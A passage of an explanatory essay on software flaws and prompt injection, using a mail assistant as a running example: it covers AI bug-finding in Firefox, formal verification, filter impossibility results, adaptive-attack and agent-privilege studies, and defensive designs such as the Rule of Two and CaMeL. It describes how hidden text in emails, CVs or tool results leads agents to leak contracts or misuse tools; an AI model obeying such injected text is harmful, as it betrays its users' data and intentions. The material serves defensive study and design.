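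The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. The theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but they don't imply that each program has endless flaws. A program that prints the date and stops may have none. Flaws are also easy to confuse with the inputs that trigger them. Outsiders could exploit the mail database's SQL injection with infinitely many display names, but one parameterised query would block them all. Any program's code is finite, so the number of separate repairs it needs at a given moment is also finite, though it could be very large.

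Spring's better argument is that whether something is a vulnerability depends on what the system's owner wants to allow. For example, a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks is working correctly if its owner offers a public service, but is vulnerable if it should answer only the company's own staff. A change in the owner's policy can create a vulnerability without any change to the code, as the new permission did at Tymshare, so even a complete list of flaws would go out of date.

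Spring recommends distributing patches quickly and building systems that keep working when one part fails. This is good advice even if the supply of flaws is finite, because missing one flaw is enough to leave a system insecure.

### 271 flaws in one Firefox release

Mozilla bases its case on its experience using language models to search Firefox for flaws. Earlier attempts had produced too many false alarms to be practical. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, this changed when models could write and run a test for each suspected flaw and discard those they couldn't reproduce. Mozilla built its own version of this system on top of its existing fuzzing tools.

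| Reported in 2026 | Model | New flaws in Firefox | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 14 of them high |
| April | Early version of Claude Mythos Preview | 271 | Mixed |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | All high |

Anthropic reports that the first search took two weeks and found 14 high-severity flaws, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. Cyber Security News' *Mozilla Patches 423 Firefox 0-Day Vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos* gives a higher total than Mozilla's 271 because it also includes flaws found with other models.

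Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. Its argument is partly economic. When only people could find certain flaws, an attacker could spend months looking for one, while defenders had to protect the whole browser. If a machine can find every flaw people can, defenders can search all the code cheaply and the attacker's advantage shrinks. Mozilla had not found any category of flaw that people could discover but Mythos could not.

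Mozilla also argues that the model will continue to find only flaws that an elite human researcher could find, as it had so far. Firefox's developers designed its modules for people to understand, so Mozilla expects that the code, though complex, can't hide flaws beyond human comprehension.

That observation is weaker than it sounds, because experts can often understand a flaw they would never have found themselves. Mozilla's evidence cannot include flaws that neither people nor models can yet find. Like a fuzzer, the testing system also works best for failures that a test can recognise, such as memory errors.

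Mozilla described April's search as an initial evaluation, so it would be unfair to treat every later discovery as a refutation, but the later discoveries were substantial. OpenAI announced a model for security work in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) lists the model's results, including the 81 new Firefox flaws and evidence that 30 known flaws were more serious than previously thought. Schell would not have been surprised that a different searcher found more flaws.

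These figures can't show whether discovery is slowing. If the April flaws had the same share of high-severity cases as the first 22, about 172 of the 271 would have been high-severity, and 81 would be a drop of more than half. But the searches used different models and probably different amounts of computing time. A fair test would use the same model and effort to search successive versions of Firefox.

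In the November results for Linux, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for 948 of them, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model using the same set-up. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI also sent the Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. Turning a flaw into a working attack used to require expertise that few people had, which gave users some time to install a patch.

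Spring points out that attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs, then attack people who haven't installed it. A release with 271 repairs gives attackers 271 places to look. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes tools meant to automate the whole process of patching flaws as well as finding them. This seems the right priority, since a repair protects only the people who have installed it.

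### Old flaws and new code

Many of the flaws that Mythos found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest, which Anthropic says was 27 years old, was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A flaw in Firefox had survived for 20 years, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In Google's figures for Android, old code had fewer flaws per line on average, but some flaws outlast decades of searching.

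This is mostly good news for Mozilla. Nobody is adding flaws to its twenty-year-old code, so each sound repair there should reduce the total. Errata Security argued in 2008 that the same does not hold for new code.

Suppose a browser has 1,000 flaws. Searchers find and repair a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, and developers add 20 new ones. Then

flaws next month = 0.9 × flaws now + 20

The numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides can look at the same program and disagree.

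| Months from now | Flaws left if development stops | Flaws left if it continues | Found in the next month if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 12 | 282 | 426 | 43 |
| 24 | 80 | 264 | 26 |
| 60 | 2 | 201 | 20 |

If development stops, Mozilla is right and the flaws nearly run out. If development continues, the number of flaws present levels off at about 200, and searchers find 20 a month for as long as they keep looking. This resembles Ranum's description of Internet Explorer, even though nearly all the original flaws are gone.

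The monthly count also doesn't show how many flaws remain. If searchers found only one flaw in a hundred each month instead of one in ten, the total would settle at 2,000, but they would still find 20 a month. In practice, the search will probably become less effective over time, because searchers find the easiest flaws first.

Halving the number of new flaws or doubling the share that searchers find each month would halve the long-run total. Cyber Security News reports that Mozilla plans to reduce the number of new flaws that reach users by scanning each code change as it arrives.

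Mozilla warns that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their flaws may become harder to find at least as fast as the search for them improves. Mozilla therefore considers it essential to keep critical software understandable to people. Its argument that the defects can be found depends on this, so the argument applies to well-organised code and may not hold for software in general.

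### Proving that a property holds

Schell proposed making one small part of the system trustworthy instead of searching the whole system for flaws. This part, the security kernel, controls all access to information, so every other program must go through it to read or change anything. Schell describes a typical kernel as ten to twenty small routines and the hardware they control.

The designers write a mathematical model of which users may see which information. They prove that no sequence of requests can break the model's rules, then show that the kernel follows the model. If both steps succeed, programs outside the kernel cannot get around the access rules, even if they are full of bugs or hostile. Because the proof covers every possible request, it also covers attacks the designers never thought of.

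The Air Force stopped funding this work in 1976, although Karger and Schell say it was succeeding. At a 2013 conference, Schell said that techniques from the 1980s had produced "bug-free software". Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013) disagrees, arguing that such software was merely too hard to patch.

The best-known modern example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that everything its roughly 8,700 lines of C code can do is permitted by a mathematical specification, which describes the allowed results of each operation. A computer program checked every step of the proof. The proof rules out reading beyond the end of a list, for example, without anyone having to enumerate the ways an attacker might try to do it.

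The proof took about twenty person-years. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, so nobody could verify a browser this way unless proofs took much less work. It makes more sense to prove properties of a small part that the rest of the system can't bypass. Spring cites a US military research project that used formal methods and deliberately limited programming languages for aviation software, some of which went into a prototype Boeing helicopter.

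### The assumptions behind a proof

The 2009 proof holds only under certain conditions. They can go into a table much like an FMEA:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | A compiler error changes what the program does | The running kernel differs from the one in the proof |
| The hand-written machine-level code and the start-up code are correct | A programmer makes an ordinary mistake in them | The kernel starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
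| The hardware works as described | Repeated access to one row of memory changes data in the next | A program alters data it has no permission to touch |
| Devices can't write over the kernel's memory | A network card writes to the wrong place | The kernel's own records become unreliable |

The hardware failure in the third row is a real one called rowhammer. Spring cites it as a flaw that would remain even if all software were written in safer languages. Further proofs can shorten such a table. For the first row, researchers later proved that the compiled kernel matches the C code on some processors, so that version of the proof no longer has to trust the compiler.

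This table is much shorter than a list of every possible attack on an operating system, and engineers can examine each row separately. A proof checker also rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption. In that respect, a list of assumptions is more reliable than the lists students wrote for their STRIDE models, where an unrecorded assumption could remove a threat.

But the checker can't detect anything the designers left out of their model. For example, the model behind the 2009 proof doesn't represent how long operations take, so every step of the proof can be correct even if a program can learn a secret by timing the kernel's responses. The specification may also permit something it shouldn't. Spring notes that a correct implementation of a bad design is still vulnerable, and that researchers have found vulnerabilities in the specifications of widely used file formats and network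 protocols.

For the mail assistant, a team could try to prove that the tool runner never sends mail to an address the user hasn't approved. This is a realistic goal because the tool runner is ordinary code, and the proof would hold whatever the language model wrote. But a remote image could still leak the contract to an outsider, and a team that had left the image out of its data flow diagram would probably leave it out of the proof too.

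## Why open-ended language defeats a list of inputs

Even if a team proves that the tool runner never sends mail to an unapproved address, nobody knows how to prove that the agent will never call it with such an address. The agent takes English as input, and an outsider can phrase a hostile request in more ways than anyone could list.

An FMEA table can cover every possible wording with one row, "agent follows text from the mailbox as an instruction". The remedy column is harder to fill in. To stop the failure at its source, a team has to tell hostile text from harmless text before the agent acts on it.

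### Two programs with 10^1,000 inputs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible messages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) is

100,000^200 = (10^5)^200 = 10^1,000

Most possible messages are gibberish, but excluding those doesn't help much. If only ten tokens made sense at each position in a 200-token message, there would still be 10^200 messages.

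However, a program can be easy to check even when it has too many possible inputs to list. One that adds two 500-digit numbers also has 10^1,000 possible inputs, but it works column by column. Each column has one of ten digits from the first number, one of ten from the second, and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. If the program handles those 200 cases correctly and moves properly from one column to the next, it is right for every input.

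Most conventional programs that take untrusted input have some structure of this kind. A grammar, a set of rules for what each part of an input does, sorts a vast number of inputs into a few cases. Because SQL has a grammar, programmers can say exactly how a quotation mark in a display name becomes part of a query, and a parameterised query can prevent it.

English has a grammar too, but it doesn't separate instructions from other text, as the mail assistant needs. "Forward the contract to Ana" is an instruction if the user types it. In a colleague's message, it is something to mention in the summary, unless the user has asked the assistant to deal with that colleague's requests. Even a sentence that isn't phrased as an instruction can work as one: "the lawyers are still waiting for the contract" might be enough to make a helpful assistant send it. Whether a sentence is an instruction depends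 on who wrote it and what the user wants, which can't be determined from the words alone.

A filter that looks for particular words can also miss attacks because, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, attackers can change a text's language, script or individual characters and keep its meaning.

### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers against treating the two flaws as the same problem. They look alike because both let data act as an instruction. For example, a recruiter might ask a language model whether a CV meets the requirements, when the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it.

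Developers can make a database keep instructions and data apart because it treats them differently. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved email as one sequence of tokens. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore instructions between them. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but nothing in the calculation rules it out.

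David C mentions research on detecting injected text, training models to prioritize real instructions, and marking which parts of the input are data. All three are attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that language models lack. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could repair its compiler by giving it a token for each file, but there may never be an equally complete repair for a language model.

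Developers should reduce both the chance of an injection and the damage it can do, and if they can't accept the remaining risk, they should consider not using a language model for the job. There are endless ways to rephrase an attack, so they should be wary of denylists. They should also be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. David C fears the same will happen with prompt injection as companies add language models to most of their software.

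It is unclear whether the problem is permanent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A commenter replied that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different model design might keep trusted and untrusted tokens apart. The objection is reasonable, and David C makes only the weaker claim that a full solution may never come. But even perfect separation would leave a difficulty that databases don't have. A display name should never change a database query, but a user who says "do what Ana asks in her last email" wants the email to change what the assistant does.

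### What the theorems prove

If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no method can decide correctly for every program which kind it is. This is Rice's theorem, which Spring used to argue that vulnerabilities are unlimited, though it may not settle whether a perfect filter is possible.

No checker can always tell, for example, whether a program will ever send mail. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P without access to mail, then sends a message once P finishes. The new program sends mail exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

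The theorem has limited bearing on the mail assistant, because it rules out a single method that works for all programs, and the team has only one assistant to check. The assistant also always stops, because a language model does a limited amount of work for each token and developers limit the number of tokens. In principle, the team could find out what a message will do by running a sealed copy of the assistant on it, with the same documents, request and random choices. The theorem becomes relevant again if the assistant can write and run its own programs, at least if those programs have no limit on time or memory.

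Running a sealed copy takes as much computation as running the assistant, so a practical filter has to use less computation than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter works. The result holds if harmless prompts are varied enough and time-lock puzzles exist. Time-lock puzzles are problems that are quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers.

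One such puzzle starts with a number and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two secret primes. Take *n* = 33, start with 2, and square ten times. The results are 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can take a shortcut:

1. Calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.
2. Divide 2^10 = 1,024 by 20, which leaves a remainder of 4.
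3. Calculate 2^4 = 16, the same answer.

With large primes and a billion squarings, the shortcut takes only a few thousand multiplications, and nobody knows a fast way to get the answer without the primes.

In the proof, the attacker uses the answer to a puzzle to encrypt a harmful instruction, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in ordinary-looking text. The text can carry this data because a writer usually has several plausible choices for the next word, and those choices can encode it. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and decrypt the instruction, but a much faster filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the text from harmless text.

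Ball and colleagues prove several related results:

| What the filter does | Filters that fail | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | Any that run much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Checks prompts to a model that shares a secret key with the attacker | Any that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist |
| Checks prompts to a model that has a public key | Any that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists |
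| Checks outputs whose harm is hard to judge | Any efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Rewrites prompts | Efficient filters limited to certain kinds of edit | A watermark can survive those edits |

A polynomial-time filter is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which includes roughly any filter a company could run in practice. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely accept the assumptions in the first four rows, although nobody has proved them.

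Each result shows that filtering fails for some possible model, but not that it must fail for the models people use. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. It decodes hidden instructions without being prompted to, while an ordinary model would probably need decoding instructions in text that the filter could read. The results also concern prompts that produce harmful answers, which is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection, though the argument doesn't depend on who sends the prompts.

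Ball and colleagues note in their defence that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. In 2016, someone stole more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The flaw had once looked like a theoretical curiosity.

They also say that filtering outputs is trivial when the harm is easy to recognise. For the mail assistant, judging whether a message is hostile is hard, but checking whether a reply is addressed to someone outside the company is easy. The theorems don't affect that kind of check.

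### Twelve defences under attack

Theorems about contrived models can't show how well real defences work, so researchers have to measure it. Developers have often tested defences against fixed collections of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead tested 12 published defences with methods that adapt to the defence. In most of these methods, a program proposes an attack, scores the result, and uses the score to improve the next attempt. The study also included a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

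Some of the defences were against jailbreaks. The table covers most of those against prompt injection.

| Defence | Success of known attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking which text to trust, or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks (Meta SecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
| Screening text with a separate filter (four products) | – | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
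| Running the model twice (MELON) | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MELON repeats each task with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model makes the same tool calls again, the retrieved text must have caused them. But the automated attacks found text that caused a harmful call only in the run with the user's original request.

When human attackers and the automated search attempted the same scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% of them, while the humans, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

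Nasr and colleagues show that a 1% success rate for known attacks is almost no help in predicting how often new ones will succeed. Their percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because they tested each one largely as its designers had. Nor do the figures predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, because the researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

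### Agents with real privileges

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether injected text could make agents misuse real privileges, such as managing cloud servers, databases and mail. The study connected four language models to ten tool servers with 122 tools. A program generated 100 harmless user requests and 50 malicious ones. Pairing each harmless request with five randomly chosen malicious ones gave 500 cases for each model in each of two modes.

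In the first mode, called ReAct, the agent chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the previous one. In the second, plan-and-execute, it writes a complete plan before it starts.

| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| **Average** | **90.55%** | **79.05%** |

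Planning helped three of the four models, probably because an agent with a plan can detect that a new instruction isn't part of it. But the plan was only guidance, and most attacks still succeeded. Models were more cautious about some irreversible actions, such as deleting data, and often requested confirmation first.

The rates are so high partly because Zhang and colleagues crafted the malicious requests to sound plausible in context and added no defences. The models are also older than those of autumn 2026. The results are best read as a baseline for what happens when a team connects a model to powerful tools and relies on the model's judgement.

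### Developers' figures from autumn 2026

Newer models do much better on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which the firm chose from public competitions because they worked against several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a certain number of tries:

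| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another company, and most of the others had failure rates between 24% and 53% at 15 tries. Fable 5.1's remaining failures came mainly from tasks in which it operated a computer through the screen, where its failure rate was 4.1% at 15 tries. Its failure rate was 0.0% for tool use, the category closest to the mail assistant.

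The numbers depend on the test as well as the model. According to Schneier, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% at 15 tries in July and 4.8% in September. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report in between, which is the most likely explanation for the increase.

OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of attacks that arrived through outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier model. The 2.87% of indirect attacks that succeeded against GPT-6 Sol should not be compared with Anthropic's 0.1%, because the companies use different tests. VentureBeat compared the documents for models from the first half of 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single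 score on known attacks and Google gave no results for prompt injection.

Anthropic also published a harder test, in which the attacker was a program that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. The program then attempted each of the same scenarios 200 times against the newer models. The probes in the table are an extra safeguard that checks the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

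| Model, with thinking | Successful tries | Scenarios broken | Successful tries with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

In coding, the attacks in Gray Swan's collection of known attacks had a 0.3% success rate against Fable 5.1 within 15 tries. The trained attacker broke 31 of 40 scenarios. It had more tries, but that alone can't explain the difference.

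### What a small rate means when the attacker can try again

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At 1% per try, 100 tries give 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

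If the model improves tenfold, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries. That is an obstacle for an attacker who makes each try by hand, but not for one who sends thousands of emails.

Real tries are rarely independent. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others are very hard, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one, and the next 50 tries are less promising than the first. The formula then overestimates the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model that show the effect:

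| Tries | Measured success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The same happened with Fable 5.1 and its probes. At a success rate of 2.05% per try, 200 independent tries would break about 98% of scenarios, but with 200 tries at each scenario the attacker broke 18 of 40, or 45%.

The formula underestimates the danger if the attacker learns from each failure. Suppose the success rate starts at 1% and doubles after every ten tries. The chance of at least one success in 40 tries is then

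1 − 0.99^10 × 0.98^10 × 0.96^10 × 0.92^10 ≈ 79%

compared with 33% at a constant 1%. The doubling is invented, but adaptive attacks depend on this kind of learning.

Sending one message to many people raises a different problem. If a hostile email goes to 1,000 assistants and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the average is one success per mailing, but the successes may not be spread evenly. If all the assistants use the same model and similar instructions, a particular wording will tend to work on many of them or on none. At the extreme, 999 of every 1,000 mailings fail and the other one works on every assistant. A company could see no incidents for years and then lose documents from every mailbox on the same morning.

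### The case for training and filtering

People who train models and build filters have made clear progress. Anthropic's lowest attack success rate at 15 tries is now 1.0%, and Schneier, who thinks the general problem is unsolvable, says developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. A team that chooses a robust model will almost certainly face fewer successful attacks than one that doesn't.

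It is less clear how much of this progress would hold against a determined attacker. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of known attacks fell from 6.5% to 1.0% at 15 tries. The trained attacker broke 31 of 40 scenarios against each model, and its success rate per try barely changed. The two results don't conflict, because the tests cover different tasks, but a company worried about targeted attacks should give more weight to the trained-attacker test.

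Better attacks can also hide or reverse improvements in models. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test in February 2026. The later models did much worse in September, most likely because they faced a stronger attacker. Even if the 129 browser scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will do, a result with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% (3/129).

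A better argument is that a lower success rate forces attackers to make more tries, which makes them easier to detect. If the success rate on the first try falls from 0.6% to 0.1%, an attacker needs about 690 independent tries, rather than about 115, for an even chance of success. Someone who wants one particular person's contract can't easily send that person 690 strange emails unnoticed. Anthropic adds that its trained attacker had unusual advantages, since real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection with every try. David C recommends looking for failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker who is still refining the wording. None of this hinders an attacker who first practises on a private copy of the system.

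Adding a layer of defense makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but an attacker with many tries needs only one that gets past both the probes and the model. Anthropic's probes stopped about 78% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1 and about six in seven against Opus 5, so they are still worth having. However, they reduced the number of broken scenarios for Fable 5.1 only from 31 to 18.

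In its coding product, Anthropic also uses a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat the check on incoming text and the check on outgoing actions independently. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of attacks, 1% get through when their mistakes are unrelated and 10% when they miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could still get past several filters combined, so adding another filter that judges the same text may help less than it would if its mistakes were unrelated to the others'. A rule that allows mail only to approved addresses makes different mistakes from a text filter because it doesn't examine the text.

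## Designs that limit what untrusted text can cause

A team can list the tools it has given an agent, the permissions behind them, and the routes by which data can leave, though it can't list every message an outsider might send. Designs built on such lists assume that some hostile text will get past the model, and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. For example, a company can write down and check a list of approved addresses to which the agent may send data.

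### Listing actions instead of inputs

The mail assistant can search the mailbox, open a document, send mail and show the user an answer. Without further protection, anyone whose text reaches the assistant's input can influence every detail of these actions, although few of those details need to depend on text from strangers.

| Action | Argument | Who needs to influence it | Worst effect if hostile text controls it |
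|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Search words | User | Agent collects password-reset messages |
| Open a document | Document's name | User; sometimes a correspondent who asks for it | The contract enters the agent's input |
| Send mail | Recipient | User | The contract goes to an outsider |
| Send mail | Body and attachments | User; authors of the mail it draws on | A colleague receives a false request in the user's name |
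| Show an answer | Text | User; authors of the mail it draws on | User acts on a false summary |
| Show an answer | Images from outside addresses | Nobody | Private text leaves in an image's address |

These six rows cover every possible wording of a hostile message. They also show which repairs are easy. Nobody needs outside images, so the team can block them with little loss. The recipient should come from the user, and ordinary code can check that it does. The body is much harder to protect, because a useful reply often has to repeat something from the message it answers.

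Searching and opening private text do no harm by themselves, because the text stays inside the assistant. They become dangerous when the assistant has also read hostile text and can send data out.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. These are three of the four conditions in the mail assistant's tree. The fourth is that the agent follows the hostile text, which a team has to assume will sometimes happen. Willison's three conditions are under an AND gate, so removing any one of them eliminates all four minimal cut sets.

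Willison lists leaks of this kind in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could be sent out. That doesn't protect people who connect tools from different vendors, because one tool may provide access to private data and another may be able to send it out. GitHub's official MCP server met all three conditions by itself, because it could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

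Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to attacks that change something without stealing data. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person who approves its actions. Meta's main example is a mail bot, and it describes three ways to make the bot comply. Each has a weakness when applied to the mail assistant.

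| What the team removes | Resulting mail assistant | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Reads mail only from trusted senders | An outsider may use a false sender name or a colleague's stolen account |
| Private data | Works in a test environment | Can't help with the user's real mail |
| Free communication | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Remote images remain an exit unless the team blocks them too |

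The limit to one session also matters because an assistant with memory can store a hostile instruction in one session and act on it in another. Microsoft's red team built such an assistant and has to treat its memory as untrusted input.

The two rules cover different harms:

| Harm | Does the lethal trifecta cover it? | Does the Rule of Two cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text makes the agent send out a contract | Yes | Yes |
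| Hostile text makes the agent delete the user's mail | No | Yes |
| Hostile text makes an agent without private data post spam | No | No |
| Hostile text puts a false statement in a summary | No | No |
| The agent sends a file to the wrong person by mistake | No | No |

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two because the trifecta covers only data theft, but objected that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input combined with the ability to change things as safe. An agent with that combination can do damage without access to anything private. This objection is the reason for the third row. Making an exception for that combination would make the rule less simple.

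The main advantage of both rules is that they are simple enough for a team to apply in a meeting. But both forbid an assistant that reads strangers' mail, consults the user's documents and sends replies without supervision, which is roughly what people want from a mail assistant.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, look for restrictions that leave more of the agent's usefulness intact. They think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can give reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents can. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns:

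| Pattern | What it forbids | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model may not see the results of its actions; it only picks from a fixed list | The agent can't handle requests the developers didn't foresee, or reason about what it finds |
| Plan-then-execute | Untrusted text may not add actions to a plan made beforehand | The agent can't change course after reading something |
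| Map-reduce | A model that reads a document may not use tools, and may return only a restricted answer such as yes or no | The task must split into separate documents |
| Dual LLM | The model that plans may not read untrusted text, and the model that reads it may not use tools | The planner has to work with values it can't see |
| Code-then-execute | The agent may not depart from a program written before it reads untrusted data | The program has to anticipate every case |
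| Context-minimisation | The user's request may not remain in the input when the model writes its reply | The reply can't take account of details in the request |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and send them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by sending a fake invoice, but the file can't affect how the agent treats the others.

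Context-minimisation deals with a different attacker, the user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to make it offer a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, then discards the customer's words before it writes the reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent, including an email and calendar assistant much like the running example. They consider three designs for the assistant.

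The simplest design has the user confirm every consequential action. This is a small burden on a desktop computer but a larger one on a smartwatch that reads drafts aloud. Even a careful user can miss private data that the agent has encoded in characters that don't appear on the screen. Exempting mail to colleagues is risky even though it can't leak anything outside the company, because an attacker may want the assistant to ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

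With plan-then-execute or code-then-execute, the assistant fixes its actions before it opens any mail. This makes the assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions seldom needs to depend on what strangers write. The plan needs some flexibility, though. To tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, for example, the assistant has to send an unknown number of messages to people it hasn't identified yet. These patterns protect the choice and order of actions but not their arguments. If the user replies to an attacker's email, hidden text in that email could still cause the reply to include private information.

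The dual LLM pattern has a similar gap. A model without tools drafts the reply, and the planning model sends the draft without reading it. The drafting model can put anything it was given into that draft. The team could give it only the message that needs a reply, but then it couldn't answer questions that depend on the user's other mail, which is one of the assistant's tasks.

A short list of permitted actions can also allow more than it appears to. In another case, an agent that organises files commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Hostile text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

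### How CaMeL handles a request

Google DeepMind published CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") in 2025. It combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns and adds checks on the arguments. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it turns the user's request into a program and tracks where every value in that program came from.

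Suppose the user tells the mail assistant to send Ana the contract she asked for in her last email. A planning model might write:

```
message = last_email(sender="Ana")
title = ask_reader("Which document does this ask for?", message)
document = open_document(title)
send_mail(recipient=address_book("Ana"), attachment=document)
```

CaMeL then works as follows:

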